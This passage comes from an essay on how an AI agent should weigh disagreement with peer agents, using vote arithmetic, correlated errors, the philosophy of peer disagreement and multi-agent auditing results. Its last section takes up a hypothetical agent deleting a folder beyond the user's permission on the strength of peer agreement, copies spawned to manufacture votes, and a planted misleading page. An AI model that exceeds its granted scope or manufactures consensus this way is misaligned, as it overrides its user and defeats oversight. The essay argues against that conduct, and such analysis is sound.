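For agents that are 80% accurate, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, and a standard normal variable exceeds that value about 14% of the time. The majority's error rate therefore never falls below about 14%, however many agents are added, compared with 20% for a single agent. Three independent agents with the same accuracy would err only 10.4% of the time by majority vote. At a correlation of 0.2, the lowest possible error rate is 3%, and as the correlation approaches 1, it rises to the 20% of a single agent.

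(The correlation ρ between scores is higher than the correlation r between right and wrong answers. At 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37.)

Li and Hai tested whether modelling these correlations leads to better decisions, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. On half of the items, Li and Hai estimated how accurate the models were and how their errors correlated. They used these estimates to choose how many votes a committee should need before it accepts an item, then measured the loss from the resulting mistakes on the other half.

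On their scale, simple majority voting had an average cost of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit the relative costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, while assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50, and modelling the correlations reduced it to 50.77. The last reduction is real, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.33 points, but it is less than a fifth of the total. Ignoring correlation therefore doesn't always make a committee's decisions much worse. The assumption of independence matters most to a dissenter, who needs to know how much evidence a single lopsided vote provides.

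Shared evidence sets a similar limit. Condorcet's model assumes that votes are independent once the truth is fixed. But Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes depend on the facts only through the testimony and exhibits they all see. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Dietrich and List add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If evidence of a certain kind misleads 10% of the time and the court demands 95% certainty, adding jurors can't meet that standard.

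The dissenter may be in the same position. Suppose all eight agents read the same packet of web sources, such packets point to the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each agent independently reads a packet correctly 75% of the time. Each agent is then right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, as before. A seven-to-one vote for B makes it 729 times as likely that the packet points to B as that it points to A, so the dissenter has almost certainly misread it. But B is only about 90% likely to be right, because the packet may be misleading.

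So the dissenter should change its answer to B. But in the earlier example of the deleted files, the agent needed 91% confidence before acting on B. Agents who read the same packet could never provide that, no matter how many of them agreed, though a second packet from different sources might.

### The dissenter's odds again

The dissenter usually doesn't know how its peers are connected. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the seven act as one voter, with a single answer that is right 70% of the time, and a 40% chance that they are independent. In either case, the dissenter's own errors are independent of theirs. The probability of seeing seven B's and one A is then

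if B is true: 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7^7) = 0.136

if A is true: 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3^7) = 0.126.

The two are nearly equal, and B is only about 52% likely.

A 40% chance of independence adds little support for B because the votes are also evidence about whether the agents are connected. A bloc is always unanimous, whereas seven independent agents that are each right 70% of the time are unanimous only about 8% of the time. Seven identical answers therefore raise the probability of a bloc from 60% to 96%. The next table shows how much even a slight suspicion of a bloc changes the result.

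| Chance, before the vote, that the seven act as one | Chance that B is right after a 7–1 vote |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

This sensitivity makes the majority's case look fragile, but it is also a problem for people who want to discount dependent votes. A dissenter should be very confident in B if it puts the chance of a bloc at 1%, but much less sure if it puts it at 10%, and few agents could justify one figure over the other.

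Oddly, the model also makes a weaker majority much stronger evidence. If one of the seven had answered A, they couldn't have been a bloc, so the vote of six to two would make B 96.7% likely. This is partly because the model assumes that the peers either all answer as a bloc or all answer independently. In reality, six of them might share a source that the seventh lacks. But too much agreement can be a bad sign even without such an extreme assumption.

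### When unanimity is a warning

If agents are independent, a unanimous answer becomes more reliable with each additional agent. Sasahara and colleagues calculate the chance that K unanimous agents are right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where p is the chance that an agent is right and q is the chance that it is wrong. They also stress that a panel whose agents are all wrong looks exactly like one whose agents are all right.

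Suppose 5% of questions are traps that every agent gets wrong, and on the rest each agent is independently right 80% of the time. Each agent is then right 76% of the time overall. The chance that n agents all give the right answer is 0.95 × 0.8^n, and the chance that they all give the wrong answer is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^n.

| Number of agents | How often they are unanimous | Chance that a unanimous answer is right | The same chance if 76% agents erred independently |
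|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 89% | 97% |
| 7 | 25% | 80% | 99.97% |
| 15 | 8% | 40% | over 99.99% |

Fifteen agents that are each 80% accurate hardly ever all agree on an ordinary question, but they always agree on a trap question. So when all fifteen agree, the question is more likely a trap than not, even though traps are rare. Gunn and colleagues analyzed this effect, called the paradox of unanimity, in 2016. Under these assumptions, unanimity is most reliable with three agents and becomes less reliable with each additional agent.

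The paradox gives anyone relying on a unanimous panel a reason for caution, but it doesn't automatically support a dissenter. If every agent falls for a trap, then the dissenter's own answer shows that this question isn't one, and the majority is very probably right. To justify standing by A, the dissenter needs a reason to think that the others would fall for the trap but it wouldn't. For example, it might come from a different developer or have used a tool that the others lacked.

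Such a reason can change the result completely. Suppose the traps catch only the peers, and the dissenter is independently right 80% of the time on every question. Seven unanimous peers are also right 80% of the time, so A and B are about equally likely. Fifteen unanimous peers are right only 40% of the time, so the dissenter should be about 86% confident in A. Treating the fifteen as one voter could never produce this result, because it would at most bring the odds back to even, and here the group is worth less than one voter.

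These results depend heavily on how common traps are. If one question in a thousand is a trap, instead of one in twenty, seven unanimous agents are right 99.5% of the time and fifteen are right 97% of the time. The rate of traps probably varies widely between subjects, since the unanimous answers of Liu's four models were much less reliable on graduate-level science than on competition mathematics.

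Correlated errors also make unanimity a weaker safeguard when agents screen something dangerous. Suppose five reviewers each approve a quarter of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, all five approve about one bad proposal in a thousand, but as the correlation between their errors approaches 1, that rate rises towards one in four. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

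### Does a follower who checks still count?

Under the strictest version of the independence requirement, an opinion that rests entirely on someone else's adds nothing. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this isn't always true, although he agrees with Goldman that judging by how many experts are on each side is often a bad idea. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, explain his objection with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold because one meteorologist said so. They would have believed it even if the meteorologist had been wrong. But they may have chosen that meteorologist because of a good record. They know little about weather but something about forecasters, so their trust is a reason to trust the forecast.

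Jennifer Lackey goes further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She distinguishes two kinds of follower. An autonomous follower considers whether the source is reliable, compares the claim with what else they know and watches for signs of error. Their agreement adds support, even if their belief rests completely on the source. A non-autonomous follower accepts whatever the source says, as a very young child accepts what its parents say. Lackey grants that this second kind of agreement adds no support, but she thinks the simpler explanation is that someone so uncritical isn't a peer. She concludes that the number of real peers who agree still matters, even when their opinions aren't independent.

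Barnett's reply begins with the definition of "peer". Lackey defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and equally good at reasoning about it. But if peers only have to be equally likely to be right, someone who copies a reliable source is as much a peer as the source. We then need a principle about dependence to explain why the copied opinion doesn't count.

In his main counterexample, Dawn judges the sex of chicks by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good grounds for trusting their own, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because one of two equally reliable methods has failed and it could have been either. The millions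 therefore count as one opinion, even though they reason carefully, don't copy each other and may never have met.

Barnett concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it. One opinion depends completely on another if, given everything you knew in advance, learning the second would make you certain of the first. The two together are then worth no more than one. This explains the chicken example and supports most of what Coady and Lackey argue. Barnett separates two things that a follower might check.

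A follower can check the answer. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but looks them over and catches half of her mistakes. His agreement counts because he might have disagreed. If Beth is right 70% of the time and Chad never changes a right answer, he agrees with all her right answers and half her wrong ones, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right. Their shared answer is 82% likely to be right, compared with 84% for two independent people who are each right 70% of the time.

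Chad might instead check only whether Beth is generally reliable, and then copy her exam answer. If you didn't know the result of his check, you can infer from his agreement that he found her reliable, which gives you a reason to trust her. If you already knew he had found her reliable, his copying gives you no further reason to trust her.

That distinction limits how much weight Coady's argument gives the seven peers. If six of them adopted the seventh's answer because of its good record, their agreement would add nothing to the dissenter's existing information that the seventh is right 70% of the time. If they had tested its reasoning and would have objected to a mistake, each would deserve some weight, and how much again depends on Goldman's ratio. A reviewing agent that approves 99% of correct findings and 90% of mistaken ones passes his test, but its approval multiplies the odds that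 a finding is correct by only 1.1.

Goldman and Lackey disagree mainly over whether to call a careful follower's opinion "dependent". Goldman's second way of passing the test already covers a follower who looks for flaws, and Lackey doesn't defend one who only repeats what others say. An AI agent can ignore the label and estimate how likely each peer would have been to object to a wrong answer.

Barnett's other cases are useful for spotting votes that only appear to be additional:

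- Dawn asks three reliable friends and adopts the most popular answer. She may well be more accurate than any of them, but if you already know their three answers, hers adds nothing. The same is true of an AI agent that collects a panel's answers and reports the majority.
- Chad copies Beth's answer when she is at her most confident and otherwise works through the problem himself. His agreement is worth nothing in the first case and something in the second. Dependence belongs to particular opinions, so one figure for how closely two agents are linked can be misleading on a given question.
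- Two people with complementary skills are each right five times out of six and never make a mistake on the same question. If they agree, they are certainly right. Their agreement is worth more than that of two independent people.

This last case shows that a panel can do better than independence. A developer choosing a second model should prefer one that tends to succeed where the first fails, even if it is no more accurate overall.

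### Copies of the dissenter and copies of someone else

A second run of the same model with the same prompt and no randomness adds nothing, because its answer is fully predictable from the first. Ordinary resamples can differ by chance, but their mistakes are still highly correlated. For most of the models Li and Hai tested, the correlation between resamples was close to 1.

Whether a dissenter should ignore seven resamples depends on which model they come from. Suppose a model has a usual answer to each question, which it gives 90% of the time, and that the usual answer is right on 75% of questions. A single answer from the model is then right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

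If the dissenter is itself a run of this model, a seven-to-one vote makes it almost certain that B is the model's usual answer and that A was a slip. The dissenter should switch to B, which is 75% likely to be right. Seven thousand more runs answering B wouldn't raise that figure, because they would only confirm that B is the model's usual answer.

If the seven are runs of a different model, whose mistakes are unrelated to the dissenter's, the same vote makes B only 56% likely. The dissenter could then run itself again a few times. If it keeps answering A, that shows A is its usual answer. Each model's usual answer is right 75% of the time, so A and B are now equally likely, regardless of the seven-to-one vote.

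A copy that has seen different material is more useful. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that when two experts disagree, what you should think depends on what you know about how their evidence is related, such as whether they share none of it or a known proportion. Copies of one model are an unusually clear example because they have the same training and differ mainly in what they have read since.

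Suppose that seven copies each read a different document, that documents like these independently point to the right answer 70% of the time, and that the model always understands them correctly. Each copy's answer then counts as a full vote, and seven votes for B against the dissenter's one for A bring the probability that B is right back to 99.4%. If all seven had read the same document, their answers would count as one vote, so having read the same document matters much more here than being copies.

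Different documents can't correct a fault in the model, though. If the model reads every document as supporting the opposite answer on 5% of questions, even unlimited documents can't make B more than 95% likely. A different model reading the same documents might catch the mistake, but another copy would repeat it.

A dissenting agent can also interpret a copy's answer more easily than another model's, because the copy reasons the same way it does. If the copy keeps answering B when rerun and the dissenter keeps answering A, they almost certainly disagree because they have read different documents. The copy's answer is therefore evidence of what the dissenter would have concluded from the copy's document. This evidence is incomplete because neither agent has seen both documents, and the obvious remedy is for the copy to share its document with the dissenter.

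## The case for judging the reasons instead of counting heads

Once the copy has shared its document, the dissenter can read it instead of relying on the copy's answer. The same is true of arguments. If the seven agents explain why they chose B, the dissenter can examine their reasons, and it seems odd to keep counting votes. Thomas Kelly has defended a strong version of this idea and, later, a weaker one.

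### Right reasons and total evidence

*The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) considers peers who have seen the same evidence and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. People who think such peers should give way to each other usually argue that nothing distinguishes them. Kelly replies that one may have weighed the evidence correctly and the other incorrectly, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a game. On this *right reasons view*, the peer who judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion, and the other should change theirs.

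One argument for judging only the reasons is that counting a peer's opinion as well means counting the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because they drive recklessly on average, but if it could observe how a particular teenager drives, age would add nothing. A peer's belief similarly stands in for the evidence behind it. The peer doesn't list "I believe B" among the reasons for B, so it is awkward for someone who has read those reasons to add the belief as another. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive.

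Kelly also points out that the number of people who hold a view can be an accident. Philosophers disagree about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, but Kelly imagines a world with the same arguments where everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favor one answer. It seems doubtful that a student who knows all the arguments should reach a different conclusion in that world than in ours. A developer can easily raise the number of AI agents that favor B by launching 700 instead of seven, but that doesn't improve the argument for B.

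Kelly (2011) retreats from the strong version in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Suppose a mathematician working alone finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, but colleagues who examine it separately all wrongly judge it unsound. The mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain that the proof is valid. People who reason well usually have some sense that they have, but that sense is fallible. The colleagues' verdicts are *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about whether you have handled your other evidence correctly.

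On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and your peers' opinions of it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20% for a claim. You correctly arrive at 20%, but a peer arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, in the simple form Kelly attacks, you should both move to 50%. Kelly thinks you should both be between 20% and 50%, because the original evidence still counts.

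Kelly accepts that as the number of independent peers grows, their opinions come to outweigh the original evidence almost completely, so even a dissenter with flawless reasoning should eventually give way. Copies of a model wouldn't count as independent, because Kelly treats two people as one if they are sure to respond to evidence in the same way.

### How this differs from stubbornness

A stubborn agent gives its answer extra weight because the answer is its own. Kelly rejects that policy as firmly as Elga does, and replies that Elga's bootstrapping argument therefore doesn't apply to the total evidence view. On that view, the agent should conclude in some disputes that its peer made the mistake and in others that it made the mistake itself, depending on the reasons.

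An agent may also lose respect for a peer over a series of disputes. In Kelly's example, a student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, then spends the term defending positions with flimsy arguments. You may reasonably stop considering the student a peer, provided the arguments really were flimsy and didn't just seem that way because you were too dogmatic to see their merits.

That proviso separates Kelly's view from stubbornness, but it is also the view's weak point, because an agent that reasoned badly has no right to hold firm but will often think it reasoned well. This matters least when the reasoning can be checked in some other way.

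### Where checking is cheaper than solving

Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying the factors to check the answer takes almost none. A program called a proof checker can verify that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, and anyone can run a piece of code to see whether it crashes.

Suppose the eight agents must say whether n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from zero upwards. Seven answer yes (B), because they have tried many small values and always got a prime. The dissenter answers no (A) and offers n = 40:

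40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41.

The formula gives a prime for every integer from 0 to 39, so the seven had good but misleading evidence. If the dissenter's arithmetic is right, B is false no matter how many agents believe it. The votes now matter only as a reason to suspect the arithmetic.

Suppose a program checks the counterexample and confirms it. The program would always confirm it if A were true, and would do so by mistake once in 10,000 times if B were true. Before the check, the seven independent votes against one made B about 161 times as likely as A. The program's result is 10,000 times as likely if A is true, so A is now about 62 times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of 98.4%.

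By the same arithmetic, this check is worth about 11 independent votes. A large enough independent majority could still outweigh it, as Kelly's mathematician found. But when the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the rough formula for effective votes implies that no number of votes is worth more than 2.5 independent ones, so the check outweighs any number of such agents. The seven also voted before they saw the counterexample, and each of them can now check it by doing the multiplication.

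Easy checks can often settle a question in only one direction. One crash refutes the claim that a program works on every input, but a hundred successful runs don't prove it, because they leave other inputs untested. On Anthropic's team of agents searching for security flaws, an agent that believed a flaw was real could demonstrate it with a working attack, but reviewers who thought the code was safe would have no equally conclusive evidence. A check can also test the wrong thing. For example, a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from the one its user had in mind.

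Supporters of the equal weight view can accept all this. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen returns to the restaurant bill, but now one diner works out the shares on paper, repeats the sum several ways on a calculator and gets $43 every time. The friend, who appears to have been just as careful, announces $45. Christensen thinks the diner should remain confident. Ordinary slips explain most disagreements about mental arithmetic, but repeated checking makes them very unlikely. That leaves stranger explanations, such as someone joking, lying, being drunk or only pretending to check. The diner can rule out most of these in their own case but not in the friend's.

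This reasoning doesn't assume that $43 is correct, because the diner could have accepted it before seeing the bill. An AI agent with a log of its own test run is in a similar position when its peers only say that they ran the test too. If they post their logs, the agent no longer has more evidence about its own run than about theirs.

### Finding where the reasoning splits

When no mechanical check is available, someone has to read the arguments. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a system for this called AgentAuditor. It works as follows:

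1. The system divides each agent's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. If a step is close enough in meaning to one already at that point in the tree, the two share a node. Otherwise the new step starts a branch. Many agents that give the same argument therefore form a single branch.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by looking for correct facts and arithmetic, valid logic, attention to the question's conditions, reasonable assumptions and concise reasoning.
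4. The system follows the chosen branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can keep several branches open in case the auditor makes an early mistake.

In one example, three agents had to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends. Each friend would eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza had 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza had eight. One agent added the two kinds of slices together, although the pizzas had different numbers of slices. Another counted Kate, who was named in the question, as a seventh eater. Only the third agent got the right answer, three pizzas of each kind. Majority voting chose a wrong answer, while the auditor caught both mistakes at the points where the agents' reasoning diverged.

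The researchers also trained the auditor on disputes with known answers. They varied whether the right branch had more or fewer supporters, so that the auditor couldn't learn to just pick the popular one. They then compared the system with a majority vote and with a model judge that read the complete solutions and picked one. All the models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and worked in groups of three.

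| Question set | Majority vote | Model judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.52% | 83.17% | 87.43% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 19.28% | 18.07% | 24.65% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.85% | 55.20% | 57.93% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.59% | 67.02% | 69.65% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 29.79% | 30.45% | 34.17% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.87% | 58.53% | 63.37% |

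The agents debated before answering the first four sets. The researchers repeated those tests with three other ways of organizing the agents, and AgentAuditor beat the vote by about 3.2 points on average. The model judge did no better than the vote overall, so asking a model to read the reasons isn't enough by itself.

Results on GSM8K show why the judge did so poorly. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept its answer 97.3% of the time, and the judge kept it 89.6% of the time. When only a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65.4% of the time, and the judge found it 6.7% of the time. At these rates, AgentAuditor improves on the majority vote if there are more than about four cases where only a minority is right for every 100 where the majority is right, while the judge would need more than about 155.

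On TriviaQA, AgentAuditor rejected the majority's answer on 25.6% of the questions where the agents disagreed. In those cases its own choice was right 38.8% of the time, and the change in overall accuracy implies that the majority's answer was right only about 13% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, both were wrong. The judge rejected the majority's answer on 45.7% of disputed questions. Its choice was then right 29.8% of the time, compared with about 35% for the answers it rejected. A dissenter who reads the arguments and still prefers A could be right more often than the majority in such cases, as AgentAuditor was, or less often, as the judge was.

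AgentAuditor can only choose among the answers it receives. No agent had answered correctly in 83.1% of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. When the agents are unanimous, there is no dispute to resolve, but unanimous answers can be wrong. On MuSiQue the three agents agreed on 40.1% of questions and were right on only 37.6% of those. The benefit also shrank as the models improved, and today's leading models are far stronger than those tested. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest, whose majority vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

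The experiment also doesn't test judging reasons alone, because the auditor was instructed to ignore popularity but could still see how many agents supported each branch. The order of the branches sometimes affected close calls too. When the researchers shuffled it, the auditor changed its decision on 11.9% of MuSiQue questions and 6.1% of TriviaQA questions, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

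### When the judge has the same blind spot

The auditor usually came from the same model family as the agents it was judging. A model that finds a faulty step convincing in its own reasoning may well accept the same step in another agent's. The dissenter has the same problem when it judges its peers' arguments against its own.

Suppose the dissenter reads the case for B and thinks it sees a flaw. How strongly this counts against B depends on how much more often the dissenter thinks it sees flaws in wrong arguments than in right ones. If it does so for 80% of wrong arguments and 20% of right ones, the odds on A quadruple. If the seven peers who favor B are independent, B is still 97.6% likely. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, B was only 71% likely to begin with, and A is now about 62% likely.

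However, an agent that is already convinced of A may find fault with almost any argument for B. If it sees flaws in 95% of wrong arguments and 90% of right ones, finding a flaw multiplies the odds that an argument is wrong by less than 1.06. The agent would then learn almost nothing from reading the arguments, though it might feel just as sure that it had found a flaw.

Christensen makes a similar point with an imaginary trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that you took the drug, you should be much less confident than usual in your solution to an algebra problem, even if you took the placebo and reasoned perfectly. A bystander solving the same problem can ignore the chance that you were drugged. A peer's disagreement is partly like that chance, because it is evidence that your own reasoning has gone wrong.

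Kelly agrees that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, but denies that this makes the two equally good grounds for belief. A valid proof is still extremely strong evidence when one colleague fails to follow it. Kelly also argues that ignoring the quality of the reasoning has absurd results. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it would be reasonable for them to split the difference and settle on 80%, even though both badly misjudged the evidence.

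Christensen replies that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to a disagreement, so people can follow it correctly and still hold an unreasonable belief because of an earlier mistake. He even agrees with Kelly that an onlooker who correctly reads the evidence as supporting 20% confidence, and then meets one peer at 20% and another at 80%, should end up below 50%. But the peer who started at 20% should move to about 50%, because people can't use their own opinion to check their own reasoning.

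*More Hope for Conciliationism* explains that this dispute is hard to settle because you seem to ignore part of your evidence whether you revise your belief or keep it. But Christensen's position is easier for an agent to apply when deciding what to do, because a developer can't give one instruction to agents that reasoned well and another to agents that only think they did.

Christensen's distinction between a participant and an onlooker suggests handing the dispute to an agent that took no part in it. An auditor from the same model family is only partly an onlooker, because evidence that the model handles such problems badly is also evidence about the auditor, so a different model would be better. A developer can also measure beforehand how often the auditor finds fault with right arguments and with wrong ones. Relying on that record doesn't beg the question, because the record doesn't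 depend on who is right in the current dispute.

The dissenter might instead work through the problem again. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that Christensen's ban on relying on your original reasoning could exclude only that particular run of reasoning or all reasoning of the same type. A fresh run might help settle the dispute on the first reading, but could not on the second. Another run would add little on either reading for a language model whose resamples tend to repeat the same errors. A different method would be a better test.

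### Which questions suit each view

Judging the reasons works best when an agent can point to something others can verify, such as a proof, a failing test or a sentence in a document. It also works well when the dissenter has a fact its peers lack, because they can take it into account once they see it. In these cases a single agent can be right to keep its position even when many others disagree.

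The equal weight view is stronger when agents can say little more than how things seemed to them. Kelly accepts Elga's verdict on the horse race because each person's evidence is just how the finish looked to them. Agents are in much the same position when they classify a blurry image or estimate how long a job will take. The dissenter then has little to examine besides the other agents' answers and track records.

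Many questions fall between these extremes, such as how to interpret a contract or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Agents can give reasons, but no quick test shows whose reasons are better. Feldman (2009) argues that the only general principle for handling disagreement is to follow the evidence. An agent can make that advice more specific by asking how independent its peers are and how reliably it has told good arguments from bad ones on similar questions. If it has no such record, it has little reason to hold out just because its own argument still looks convincing.

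## The case for treating agreement as information and never as permission

An agent can be convinced that an action is harmless and still lack permission to take it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting temporary files. The agent notices a large folder of old project data and thinks someone still needs it. It asks seven other agents, who say that nobody does, and their reasons convince it. The agent has the technical means to delete the folder, but the user gave it permission to delete only temporary files, and the other agents can't extend that permission by agreeing that the folder is unneeded.

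Defenders of this position say the peers' agreement doesn't permit the agent to delete the folder. The agent should weigh the seven answers as it would any other evidence about the folder. But the user asked it to delete only temporary files, and the peers can't change that request. The agent should finish the task, tell the user that the folder looks unused, and ask whether to delete it.

### What developers' rules say

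Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both take this line.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of *principal*, meaning someone whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should treat instructions in web pages, search results and messages from other sources as information. If a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should take note of the request but shouldn't carry it out just because it is in the email.

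The same rule applies to other agents. Claude sometimes acts as an orchestrator, handing parts of a task to other instances of itself, called subagents. The orchestrator is then a principal for the subagents, so they should give weight to its instructions. Their outputs are inputs to the orchestrator and have no authority over it. An AI can therefore have authority, but that authority comes from its role and doesn't grow with the number of agents that agree. Even if a hundred subagents recommend the same step, their agreement doesn't authorize the orchestrator to take it.

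OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its instructions for particular settings, then developers' instructions, then users', and finally defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. If an agent consulted its peers through a tool, their answers would therefore have no authority without such delegation.

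The document also requires an agent to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, even if exceeding that scope seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would help, the agent should ask for it. An agent that delegates work must hold its subagents to the same scope and make sure they obey requests to stop.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the ranking essentially unchanged from the old version. The new version adds that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, and it includes a new section on supporting human oversight. Mowshowitz regrets that the rule on controlling side effects was moved down to a level where users can override it, but this change still leaves the decision with a person.

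These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit their models don't always comply. OpenAI measured how often its models followed the earlier rules and got 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of rule, so the rate at which a model mistakes its peers' agreement for approval could be much higher or lower.

### Why votes don't add up to authority

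Agents are easy to copy. If enough votes could authorise an action, an agent trying to delete a folder could launch copies of itself until it had enough. An attacker could get the same result by planting a misleading page where all the agents would read it.

Copies may also share the fault that a person is there to catch. Training can unintentionally leave a model with mistaken views or harmful values, which is why Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. If a model has such a fault, its copies will probably approve each other's mistakes, and their agreement will look as reassuring as it does when they are right.

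Agreement among AI agents can't create a permission that no person has granted, but a person can choose to grant permission through a vote. A developer might tell a system to merge new code whenever four of five reviewing agents approve it. The votes then authorise the merge, but only because the developer made that rule, and the developer can withdraw it at any time. The "never" in "never as permission" is too strong if it rules out this kind of arrangement.

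The case is harder when the agents agree about the permission itself. Suppose the seven report that the user has already approved the deletion. This is testimony about a fact, and it can be good evidence. Employees often act on a colleague's word that the boss has agreed to something, and it would be strange to forbid agents from doing the same in small matters. But if six of the seven heard it from the seventh, there is only one independent report. Before doing anything it can't undo, the agent should ask the user directly, because a mistake would do much more harm than asking.

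The rule does the most harm in an emergency. If all eight agents are sure that a valve must be closed at once and they can't reach anyone, obeying the rule could allow a flood. People can reduce this harm by granting emergency powers in advance, but they won't foresee every emergency. Anyone who accepts the rule has to accept some avoidable damage in exchange for protection when the agents are all confident and all wrong.

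### How costs set the bar

Now suppose the user replies that the agent may delete whatever it judges to be unneeded. The agent has permission, but it still has to decide how sure to be. It can compare expected damage, as in the earlier example of the deleted files. If a wrong deletion is c times as costly as wrongly keeping the folder, and p is the probability that B is right, deleting is better only if

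p > c/(c + 1),

which is the same as saying that the odds on B must be greater than c. If a wrong deletion is nine times as costly, the agent needs more than 90% confidence.

If the seven votes against the agent's own are independent, B is 99.4% likely, well above the bar. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, B is only about 71% likely, and the agent should keep the folder even though it believes nobody needs it. More votes wouldn't help much, because at that correlation any number of them counts as at most 2.5 independent votes. Even with no dissenting vote to subtract, 2.5 votes give odds of (0.7/0.3)^2.5, or about 8.3 to one, which is a probability of 89%, just short of the bar.

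If the votes are independent, on the other hand, a large enough panel can meet almost any threshold for action. Each net vote multiplies the odds by 2.3, so 17 net votes would justify an action that would do a million times as much harm as inaction if it went wrong. Few people would want 17 more agents to settle such a question. This is a good reason to keep permission separate from confidence, because a rule that only weighs harms will always permit the action once enough seemingly independent agents agree.

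### How many approvals to require

People who do let a panel decide have to choose how many approvals it needs. A *k-of-n rule* accepts a proposal if at least k of n reviewers approve it. Unanimity is the rule with k equal to n, and with k equal to one, a single approval is enough. The best k depends on the costs and also on how common bad proposals are. Li and Hai combine the two in one number:

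κ = (bad proposals ÷ good proposals) × (cost of accepting a bad one ÷ cost of rejecting a good one).

Suppose seven independent reviewers each judge both good and bad proposals correctly 70% of the time, and accepting a bad proposal does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Let κ be the odds that a proposal is bad multiplied by this harm ratio. If half of the proposals are bad, κ is 9 and the best rule requires five approvals. If one in ten is bad, κ is 1 and the best rule requires only a simple majority of four. If nine in ten are bad, κ is 81 and the best rule requires all seven. A developer who knows the harm ratio but not the rate of bad proposals could therefore choose a rule that is much too strict or much too lax.

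Li and Hai tested such rules on 1,557 items, each of which was known to be good or bad:

- 400 factual claims, each shown with a sentence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with one planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a small change that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to questions about common misconceptions

Each of the 28 models judged every item four times. Li and Hai then formed committees of three to nine votes. They scored each rule by adding the share of good items it rejected to κ times the share of bad items it accepted, then multiplying the sum by 100. Lower scores are better, and a rule that rejects everything scores 100.

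On this scale, simple majorities scored 60.25 and the rules that allowed for both costs and correlations scored 50.77, about 16% lower. Most of that reduction came from allowing for costs. Allowing for correlations changed the chosen k in 41% of cases, but many of those changes must have made little difference to the result.

A developer who is short of time should work out how harmful each kind of mistake would be before working out how correlated the reviewers are. That advice might not hold for very dangerous actions, because Li and Hai tested κ only up to 4. At a κ of 9 or 1,000, the decision depends on the rare cases in which nearly every reviewer approves something bad, and assuming independence gets those cases most wrong. Most of the models were also fairly small, and the larger ones answered with their built-in reasoning switched off, so current agents that reason before answering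 may do better.

### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

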